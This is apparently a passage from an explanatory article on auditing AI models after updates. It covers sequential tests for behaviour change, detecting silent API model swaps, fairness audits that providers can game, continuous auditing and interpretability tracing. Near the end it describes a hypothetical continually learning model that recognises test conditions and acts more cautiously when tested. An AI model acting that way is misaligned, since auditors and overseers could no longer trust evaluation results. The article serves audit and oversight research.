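The auditor first chooses a behaviour score, a function that gives each answer a number from 0 to 1. To measure toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, an automated service whose score can be read as the share of people who would find a text toxic. Over many prompts, each model produces a distribution of scores, P for M and P′ for M′. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

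D(P, P′) ≤ ε

where D is the distance between the two distributions and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change that the auditor is willing to accept. If ε is 0, any difference counts.

The distance, D, depends on a small neural network, φ, that assigns a value to each score. D is the largest difference any permitted φ can produce between the two models' average values. The values can be positive or negative, but their magnitude must stay below a cap that is less than ½.

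For each prompt, the auditor obtains an answer from both models and scores the answers as b and b′. The betting score is

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it by S after each prompt. This running product is called the wealth process, and it measures the evidence for a change. The test stops and reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the auditor will accept. The auditor trains φ only on earlier prompts, so each bet is fixed before its result is known.

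Suppose ε is 0 and φ pays 0.2 for a mild answer and −0.2 for a toxic one.

| Answer from M | Answer from M′ | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 1 |
| Toxic | Toxic | 1 |
| Mild | Toxic | 1.4 |
| Toxic | Mild | 0.6 |

If the model has not changed, the last two cases are equally likely, and the average factor is 1. Now suppose that M gives toxic answers to 10% of prompts and M′ to 28%, independently of each other. The wealth grows by 40% on 25.2% of prompts and shrinks by 40% on 7.2%. Its typical growth per prompt is

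1.4^0.252 × 0.6^0.072 ≈ 1.05

With α = 0.05, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. If the wealth grows by an average factor of 1.05 per prompt, it passes 20 after about 62 prompts (1.05⁶² ≈ 20.6). A real test usually needs more prompts because the auditor has to train φ along the way.

### Why the false-alarm rate stays below α

Imagine 1,000 auditors who all test unchanged models. Each starts with a wealth of 1, so together they have 1,000. None of their bets is favourable, so on average the total never rises, whatever they bet on and whenever they stop. The cap on payoffs prevents anyone's wealth from falling below zero. Each auditor who reaches 20 raises a false alarm and stops, keeping at least 20. If more than 50 of them did this on average, the average total would exceed 1,000, which is impossible. So on average at most 50 of the 1,000 auditors, or 5%, ever raise a false alarm, even if the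 others carry on for years. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general form of this result, Ville's inequality, in 1939.

The guarantee covers one continuous test. An auditor who starts again each month with a wealth of 1 could have up to a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the auditor can raise the threshold from 20 to 12 × 20 = 240. In the example, the number of prompts rises only from about 62 to about 114, because the wealth grows exponentially.

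The tolerance makes every bet slightly worse by dividing its factor by e^ε. If the distance between the models is at most ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε. Since e^ε is at least 1 + ε, the average factor after division is at most 1, and the argument about the 1,000 auditors still works.

A tolerance also makes real changes harder to detect. With ε = 0.02, the change from 10% to 28% toxic answers would take about 107 prompts to detect. With ε = 0.05, the wealth would tend to shrink, and the test would probably never detect the change, even though the distance between these models is 0.072 if payoffs are capped at 0.2, well above the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects changes larger than ε, but only if training produces bets that make the wealth grow reliably, and no such bet exists at ε = 0.05.

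### What Richter and colleagues found

Richter and colleagues trained three openly available models, versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on harmful answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints along the way. They compared each checkpoint with the original model, using up to 2,000 prompts and a significance level of 0.05, and repeated this 48 times. The test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more.

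To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts. This measurement is rough because they ran only 24 repetitions, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence.

In another experiment, Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation, mathematics and describing code, and its average toxicity rose each time. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than the version they had included for comparison because its training made it less likely to refuse requests. With a strict tolerance, the test detected all five changes in every run. A regression test that covered only the new tasks would have missed the rise in toxicity.

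Choosing ε is difficult because distances on this scale have no obvious meaning. Richter and colleagues used familiar changes as a reference. In the toxicity tests, they set the strict tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance when they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, including the temperature. In a translation test, they set the tolerance at the distance caused by adding a few examples to the prompt. A different model that translated much better exceeded this tolerance in nearly every run after 100 prompts. But some estimated distances kept rising as the researchers added data, so a tolerance chosen for one test may be too strict or too loose for another.

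### When the scorer changes

A change in the scoring program can also set off an alarm. Many companies use one language model, called a judge, to score another model's answers. If the supplier updates the judge, the scores can fall even though the product is the same. A company that can't tell which of the two changed could withdraw a good product update, or dismiss a real fault as a problem with the judge.

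Li proposes separating the two causes with a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored. The monitoring system regularly sends some of them to the judge again. The product cannot affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. Li runs one betting test on the anchors and another on the product. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test, or within a set period after it, the system attributes the change to the judge.

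When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. It was also right in 110 of 120 runs in which stricter scoring instructions had affected the product's scores. Mistakes can occur because a stricter judge may trigger the product alarm long before the anchor alarm, so the operator has to re-score anchors often enough. The rule also attributes the change to the judge when both the judge and the product have changed, so the operator still needs to retest the product with a reliable judge.

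Auditors who use Richter and colleagues' test can reduce this risk by saving the original model's answers as well as their scores. They can then score the old and new answers with the same version of the scoring program.

### Silent changes behind a commercial interface

Customers may want to know whether a supplier has changed a model at all, for example by substituting a cheaper version. In 2023, Chen and colleagues drew wide attention to such changes by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4, although these were labelled with different dates and neither was secretly substituted for the other. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put extra marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the text that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. Software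 that ran the answers directly would have broken, even though the code had improved.

The most dramatic finding, on prime numbers, was harder to interpret. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, critics pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only primes. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In their view, neither version could tell primes from other numbers, and only the usual guess had changed.

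The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 non-primes, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51.1%. But the non-primes included easy ones such as 16,450, while the critics had used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version may well have been better than the critics thought, but only at easy cases.

More recent methods test for any difference between two models' outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as comparing two distributions. The auditor sends the same prompts to both services and measures how similar the answers are. If both services run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other about as closely as it resembles another answer from the same service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports applying this test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed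 statistically from those of the official service. If it had passed, the result would have applied only to the prompts used.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to check a model continuously. The researchers send the model the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages from two periods. They then shuffle the samples between the periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

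In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model from its output tokens, without token probabilities. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned those probabilities. Their method uses border inputs, short prompts for which two tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most probable reply. To find these prompts, they send random ones three times each at a temperature of 0 and keep those that produce more than one reply.

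A low temperature makes these prompts very sensitive. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.3, and a small update changes the probabilities to 0.301 and 0.299. At a temperature of 1, the first token is still only about 1.007 times as likely as the second, and nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes

(0.301 / 0.299)^1000 ≈ 786

and the model almost always chooses the first token. An auditor who used to see both tokens now sees only one.

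Both papers measured accuracy on models that the researchers had altered by known amounts. The AUC column gives the chance that a method assigns a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

| Comparison | Method | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.878 |
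| 2025 | Model equality testing | $146 | 0.670 |
| 2025 | Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| 2026 | Model equality testing at temperature 0 | $67 | 0.88 |
| 2026 | Border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The 2026 comparison covers more models and includes smaller changes, so the figures are comparable only within each year. Border inputs still achieved an AUC of 0.87 when the model had been trained for just one step on one example. In the 2025 tests, low-rank adaptation was hard for every method to detect. After one step, it had changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary training had.

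The researchers could not check most of their findings on live services. Chauvin and colleagues used token probabilities to monitor 189 services, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these involved models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to stay the same. Two suppliers replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply. Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to check 53 services daily for 23 days, and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model.

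Chance can affect the results from border inputs. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples will all be the same a quarter of the time. To guard against this, the researchers used up to five prompts for each service and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

These methods show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. New chips can trigger an alarm, and a test of the first token may miss a change that only shortens the answers. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. Testing for any change is of little use for a model that changes as often as Yandex's Sona, because the operator already knows it has changed. For such a system, it is more useful to test whether a chosen behaviour has moved beyond a tolerance.

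### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A test of behaviour can detect changes only in what it scores. A toxicity test, for example, will not detect that a model has become worse at arithmetic. Richter and colleagues add that nobody yet has a good way to score some important behaviours, such as deception, and that their test is not designed to find backdoors.

A test can miss rare behaviours even with a perfect score. Suppose an update causes a model to give dangerous advice once in every 10,000 prompts. The chance that the advice never appears in n random prompts is 0.9999^n, so an auditor needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 2,000 prompts, as in the experiments on altered checkpoints, the chance is 18%.

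One appearance would not be enough for the betting test, because the cap on payoffs means a single prompt can never quite double the wealth. If the original model never gave such advice and the two models were otherwise the same, it would take at least five appearances for the wealth to reach 20, and five would take 50,000 prompts on average.

Cursor reported that its Tab model handled 400 million requests a day. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would occur 40,000 times a day. Even a release to 1% of users would produce about 400 cases a day, so a staged release of a popular product can expose rare faults that no test of practical size would find, provided that someone recognises them.

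Auditors can also choose prompts that are more likely to cause the fault. If one in 100 of the chosen prompts triggers it, 299 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. Choosing these prompts requires a good guess about what might be wrong. If a backdoor responds only to one particular phrase, even a very large set of random prompts will almost certainly not contain it.

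## Does an audit stay valid after the model is updated?

An audit checks a system against stated expectations so that someone can be held accountable for the result. Its findings describe the version that the auditor tested. If an auditor approves the lender's program in January and B's default changes it in February, customers are dealing with a version that no auditor has tested.

### The expiry argument

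The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that evaluations expire when a model learns in use. If a government institute tests a model and the model keeps learning instead of being frozen, the institute's report gradually stops describing the model in use. For example, a coding assistant might refuse to write malware when evaluators test it. Users who object to refusals are often legitimate security professionals, so an assistant that learns from users' satisfaction may come to refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it.

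Testing more often creates another problem, because the tests can become training data. The model might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. How far this happens depends on the feedback a test produces. The lender's program learns only from repayments and defaults, so it learns nothing from a fictitious application that never leads to a loan. Cursor's Tab learned from whether users accepted its suggestions, so an auditor who rejected insecure code would have been training it. Ten thousand test requests would have made up only 0.0025% of a day's traffic, too little to change Tab's general behaviour much. But they could have had a larger effect on how Tab handled similar requests, which would make later tests misleading.

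Much of the argument already applies to frozen models with frequent releases. A comprehensive audit can take several months, according to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026). OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to new snapshots twice within 48 days. At one release every five hours, Cursor's Composer could have gone through more than 400 versions during a three-month audit. Frozen versions still have an advantage, because the auditor can keep testing the same checkpoint and name it in the report. If the supplier identifies the version it runs, customers can then check whether it is the audited one.

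An evaluation result that depends on who uses the system can become invalid before the model is updated, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers an evaluation of a frozen model valid until the next update. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the grocery delivery company Instacart that suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. Unlike a measured accuracy, a proof that covers every input in a range, like those for ACAS Xu, would still hold after such a shift.

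### Statistical parity

Research on audits and updates mostly uses one property as its test case. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, compares how often a model gives two groups a favourable decision:

gap = | P(approval, given group 1) − P(approval, given group 2) |

If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap in approval rates is 0.10. An auditor can measure this gap without knowing who would have repaid a loan, which is one reason *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) uses it.

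An update can leave the gap between men's and women's approval rates unchanged and still reverse most decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the old version approves 60 of the men and 50 of the women. The new version approves the 50 women the old one refused and refuses the other 50. It also approves the 40 men the old one refused, but only 20 of the 60 men the old one approved. The approval rates are still 60% for men and 50% for women, but 180 of the 200 applicants get a different decision.

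The gap can also stay the same while relative treatment changes. If the approval rates fall to 30% for men and 20% for women, the gap is still 0.10, but women's rate has dropped from 83% of men's to 67%. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) mentions a US rule that requires employers to keep each group's selection rate at or above 80% of the highest group's. By that standard, the lender would go from passing to failing.

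The gap can also change while the model stays the same. If a large employer of women closes and 20 of the 50 women who used to qualify no longer do, the gap rises to 0.30.

### A guarantee that leaves little room for updates

Yan and Zhang ask what an auditor with black-box access can guarantee if the company may change its model after the audit. They assume the auditor knows which family the model belongs to, such as linear models. The company may switch to any member of that family that gives the same answers on the audited cases. An audit is manipulation-proof if every such model has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate.

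Random sampling does not guarantee that an audit stays valid after the model is updated. Suppose the lender refuses every man, 1,000 women apply, and the model can treat each woman differently. The gap between men's and women's approval rates then equals the women's rate. By a standard statistical bound, 24 random checks are enough to estimate that rate to within 0.25 with 90% confidence, but the lender could afterwards change its decision on any of the other 976 women. To guarantee that the gap stays within 0.25 of the estimate whatever the lender changes, the auditor has to check 500 women. With a million women, the random audit would still need only 24 checks, while the manipulation-proof audit would need 500,000.

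An auditor can do much better if the family of models is restricted. In Yan and Zhang's method, the auditor looks for two models that fit all the answers so far, one with a large gap and one with a small gap, and then asks about a case on which the two models disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one of them. The auditor stops when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so Yan and Zhang also designed a faster randomised method that needs somewhat more questions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) reports that Yan and Zhang's published implementation handles only two groups.

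If the lender's model must approve everyone above some income and no one else, ten questions can narrow the cut-off to about a thousandth of the possible range. After that the model can hardly change, so neither can the gap. Ajarra and Basu object that such a guarantee effectively rules out meaningful updates. This is slightly too strong as a general claim, because Yan and Zhang's auditor can stop while quite different models remain possible, as long as their gaps are similar. But the company still has to keep its answer on every audited case, and it can't switch from a linear model to a neural network. A program that learns in use could change one of those answers by accident. If A was among the audited applicants, this happened when B defaulted.

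### Updates that preserve the gap

Ajarra and Basu let the company change its answers, even on audited cases, as long as the gap stays the same. The company tells the auditor which family of models it may move to, called the strategic class. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the company uses now, only that model's decisions on a random sample of people. The auditor then looks for the prospect class, the models in the strategic class whose gap is within ε of the current model's. If no model in the strategic class matches the current gap exactly, the auditor uses the closest one as the reference.

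Suppose the lender's gap is 0.10 and the lender is considering four replacement models, with gaps of 0.02, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.02, the prospect class contains the second and third. Weak auditing requires the auditor to find one suitable model and estimate its gap, while strong auditing requires finding both and excluding the others.

Ajarra and Basu prove that any finite strategic class is auditable in both senses. The number of people needed for the audit grows slowly with the number of models. By the same kind of statistical bound as before, estimating one model's gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 people from each group. Estimating all the gaps at once to the same standard takes about 4,200 for 1,000 models and about 7,000 for a million. Ajarra and Basu's theorem has larger constants, but its requirement also grows with the logarithm of the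 number of models. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of people needed.

Most families of models are infinite, since a weight can take any value, so Ajarra and Basu need another measure of size. The standard one in learning theory is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that a family can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points in all 2³ = 8 ways, but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Ajarra and Basu's SP (statistical parity) dimension treats labelings as equivalent if they produce the same difference in approval rates between groups. If the three points are two men and a woman, approving only the first man is equivalent to approving only the second. Men's approval rate minus women's can be 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, so the eight labelings count as five. The SP dimension is the base-2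 logarithm of this count, about 2.3.

For n cases, with a from one group and b from the other, their formula for the count is

2ⁿ + n − 2ᵃ − 2ᵇ

which gives 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5 here. Their main theorem states that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and that the number of people required grows roughly in proportion to that dimension divided by ε².

Ajarra and Basu conclude that auditing parity requires less information than learning the whole model, but the difference is tiny for large models. As long as both groups are represented, their formula leaves at least half of the 2ⁿ patterns, so the SP dimension is at most 1 below the VC dimension. If a family of networks has a VC dimension of 10,000, its SP dimension is at least 9,999.

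They also prove that no class with an infinite VC dimension is auditable, weakly or strongly. In one step of the proof, they claim that at least three quarters of the patterns remain, which would be six out of eight, but their own example has five. Half is enough for the conclusion. Real networks have a limited number of weights and a finite VC dimension, so the obstacle to auditing them is the number of people the auditor would need.

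Strong auditing is harder when the class is infinite, because the auditor can't list every suitable model. Ajarra and Basu instead draw models at random from the class and estimate the prospect ratio, the share that preserves the gap. A ratio of 0.125 means one in eight randomly drawn models would be acceptable. The company must still get its chosen replacement checked.

Ajarra and Basu ran experiments on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS) and school students. The original model was a logistic regression, and they assumed the company wanted to replace it with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated prospect ratio was within 0.005 of the true one. The gap estimates were less accurate. The paper's results table lists errors of 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students, although Ajarra and Basu write that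 the error stayed below their tolerance of 0.005. The method took only a few milliseconds, but an auditor could not have relied on it at that tolerance.

Even a perfect version would only preserve the current gap. If the lender's gap was 0.30 before the update, every model in the prospect class would also have a gap of about 0.30. The auditor has to decide separately whether the original gap was acceptable.

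### Correcting only the audited cases

So far, the company has answered the auditor's questions honestly, but a dishonest company can adjust its answers once it knows which cases the auditor is checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators entered in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

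In an audit of statistical parity, a few false answers can be enough. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of that group in the audit. To get a gap d down to the auditor's threshold ε, the provider therefore has to falsify at least

(d − ε) × (size of the smaller group)

answers. With 200 men and 200 women, a gap of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.05, the lender can pass by reporting ten approved men as refused. Hiding an excess of 0.01 takes only two false answers out of 400.

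A company can also answer honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the gap can grow if the company keeps its answers on the audited cases but may change all the others. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, with approval rates of 60% and 50%, the lender can widen the gap by approving any of the 40 refused men or refusing any of the 50 approved women. Even if all 50 people the auditor checks are among these 90, the lender can still change the other 40 decisions, which raises the gap by 40/100, from 0.10 to 0.50. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew less than this kind of calculation predicts, because those models could not change each decision independently.

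### Hiding which cases the auditor checks

Godinot and colleagues' "oblivious" audit prevents the provider from learning which cases the auditor checks. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applicants. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so that it can't change the answers later. The auditor then picks 400 applicants at random and retrieves only their answers, without revealing which applicants it picked.

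The last step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the table contains the answers 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0 and 1 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results:

1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The provider can do this arithmetic without decrypting the numbers, so it returns an encrypted 1 that only the auditor can read. This is practical even for large tables. Godinot and colleagues measured about 0.12 seconds for one retrieval from a 1-gigabyte table.

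The provider now has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. Because the sample may by chance have a larger gap than the set, it also needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

answers, where d is now the gap in the candidate set, n is the size of the smaller group in the sample and N its size in the candidate set. In the lender's case, n is 200 and N is 1,000. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin is 0.17 and the formula gives about 220 false answers. But 100 are enough to remove the gap completely, and any more would open one in the other direction, so the formula can't guarantee 80% here. With 100 false answers, the lender would pass about three times in four. With 50, which bring the gap in the candidate set down to the threshold, it would pass about half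 the time. In the ordinary audit, ten guaranteed a pass.

The formulas for the two audits are not directly comparable, because the ordinary audit's formula gives the minimum number of false answers needed to pass, while the oblivious audit's formula gives a number that is sufficient but may not be the minimum. In the example, an honest lender with no gap at all would fail about one time in four, so 400 checks are too few for a threshold of 0.05.

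To detect falsification, the auditor includes canaries, which are cases where it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because it applied earlier as an ordinary customer. The chance that a canary exposes the provider depends on the share of answers that are false, so a provider that gives more false answers is not necessarily easier to catch. Ten false answers out of 400 is 2.5%, and so is 50 out of 2,000. Only the lender that removes the whole gap, with 100 false answers out of 2,000, reaches 5%. With 50 canaries that the provider can't recognise, the chance of catching it is 72% when 2.5% of answers are false and 92% when 5% are.

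Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and group, including these three:

| Data and groups | Caught in an ordinary audit, 50 canaries | Caught in an oblivious audit, 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech detection, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

They report that hiding the audited cases often roughly doubles the chance of detection. This partly results from their assumptions. They set the threshold at half the original gap, so a provider in an ordinary audit had to hide only half of it. In all seven combinations, the safety margin was larger than the threshold, and they assumed that a provider in an oblivious audit would remove the entire gap. A provider that accepted a higher risk of failing could falsify fewer answers and would be harder to catch.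 The rates for hate speech were low for a different reason: the smaller language group made up only 8% of the cases and the gap was tiny, so a few false answers were enough.

The oblivious audit still covers only one version of the model. The fingerprint locks in that version's answers for the candidate set, but the provider can release another version the next day. The provider would have to label the candidate set again for each version the auditor wanted to check.

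### Continuous auditing

One response is to keep auditing for as long as the system is in use. Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts from industry, auditing and research in 2022, and concluded that auditors should not give all AI systems the same validity period. They give the example of data protection certificates, which under European law can remain valid for three years, with yearly checks, if the system does not change substantially. They recommend setting the period separately for each system and watching its inputs and surroundings as well as the system itself. Several kinds of event could trigger a new check:

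| Trigger | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | B defaults | Checkpoint identifiers and access to the current version |
| New instructions or tools | The lender edits its assistant's standing instructions | Notice of the change and the version history |
| Different inputs | A large employer closes | Recent applications |
| A new use | The lender starts operating in another country | Notice of where the system is in use |
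| A result outside the tolerance | The approval gap rises from 0.10 to 0.15 | Recent decisions and each applicant's group |

A full audit after every trigger is unrealistic for some systems. Yandex's Sona, at one set of weights every ten minutes, would go through 52,560 versions between yearly audits. An operator could run a quick automatic test on each version, using the sequential tests that detect changes in behaviour, and call in an auditor only when a result falls outside the tolerance. The test has to compare each version with the audited one. If the approval gap grows by 0.001 a day, no comparison with the previous day's version will look alarming, but after a year the gap will have risen from 0.10 to about 0.47. The "drift bounds" proposed by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative work this way, by limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state before a new evaluation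 starts automatically.

But cheap tests can miss side effects. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said auditors very often have to reassess the whole system after a change, because checking only the changed part doesn't reveal all the consequences. A full reassessment is expensive, and they gave this as one of the main reasons companies avoid continually learning systems.

Continuous auditing also requires more access than a single audit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that auditors of a learning system would need its training data, its current weights and information about how it updates. An auditor can measure the approval gap with black-box access, but must also know when the model changes and which group each applicant belongs to.

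There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Brecker and colleagues interviewed experts about their experiences and expectations rather than running a trial, so their study can't show whether continuous audits catch more faults than yearly ones. The experts described monitoring tools as immature, too expensive for some uses, and able to detect a deviation only after it had happened. The interviews are four years old, so the tools may have improved. Brecker and colleagues still oppose keeping learning systems off the market just because they are hard to audit, since a frozen system can also become unreliable as the world changes.

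### When the model recognises a test

Any audit based on test cases gives misleading results if the model behaves differently during tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical scenario, without data, in which a continually learning model learns to recognize signs of a test, such as formal wording or systematic probing, and becomes more cautious when it detects them. AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed that a model can recognize when it might be being tested, but a model can consider whether a task is a test without behaving differently because of it.

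An oblivious audit does not solve this problem. It hides from the provider which of the 2,000 candidates count, but the model processes all 2,000 and may recognise the whole batch as a test. Keeping tests out of the training data creates another problem, because the provider has to know which sessions are the auditor's, and a dishonest provider could treat those sessions differently. The auditor could wait until the model has answered to identify them, but would have to do so before the next update, which would leave little time with a system that learns as quickly as Sona.

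Auditors can avoid both problems by sampling decisions that the system has already made for real users. When the lender refused A, nothing available to the lender or the program could have shown that an auditor would later pick that case. This kind of audit depends on a complete log that the lender can't alter unnoticed, and it covers only situations that have already come up. To find out whether a coding assistant will write a new kind of malware, an auditor may still have to ask it to write some.

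## How much of a single decision can interpretability trace?

An auditor who samples one of the lender's past refusals may also want to know why the program made it. For the scoring program, the contributions of income and debt fully explain the decision. Interpretability research tries to produce a similar breakdown for large models. The easiest case is a frozen model and a single input, where the main difficulty is interpreting the model's intermediate numbers.

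### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use many units called neurons to process the information at each token. Each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers that later layers take as input.

Many neurons are hard to label because each one responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes neurons as often polysemantic in this way. A likely reason is superposition. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, it has to spread each concept over several neurons.

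For example, two units can hold three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. If the text is only about Texas, the check for Texas gives 1 and the other two each give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The three concepts interfere little with each other as long as they seldom occur together. But a person who looks only at unit 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about a rhyme or a debt.

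### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find directions like these three rows. It converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In the original recipe, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

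where λ determines how strongly training favours short explanations. The second term is necessary because the same activations can have several perfect reconstructions. Equal amounts of Texas, rhyme and debt cancel out, so the activations (−0.5, 0.87) could be one part rhyme, or two parts rhyme, one part Texas and one part debt. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so training favours the first. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

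An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that a readable feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer means accounting for all those neurons.

Their alternative, the transcoder, is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can take that layer's place. It is wider than the layer it replaces, and only a few of its features are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. This shortens explanations. For one prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a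 seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

### Tracing one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

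The first step was to build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features replaces the MLP layers. On average, 235 features were active per token. Replacement models are imperfect. The best one for a smaller, 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that were very easy for the original.

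The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

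Next, they compute an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The strength of a link from one feature to another is

activation of the first feature × weight between them

which is how the lender's debt of 1 and weight of −0.76 give a contribution of −0.76. With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to each feature simply add up. Suppose a feature that makes the model more likely to answer "Austin" receives 3 from Texas features, 2 from features for naming a capital and 1 from error terms. Then a sixth of its input has no explanation.

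Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers prune it. They convert each node's inputs into shares, multiply the shares along every path to the answer, and remove the nodes with the least total influence. If Dallas supplies 60% of the input to Texas and Texas supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues show the downside of pruning for a prompt about an acronym. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from parts still in the graph, excluding error terms.

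| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

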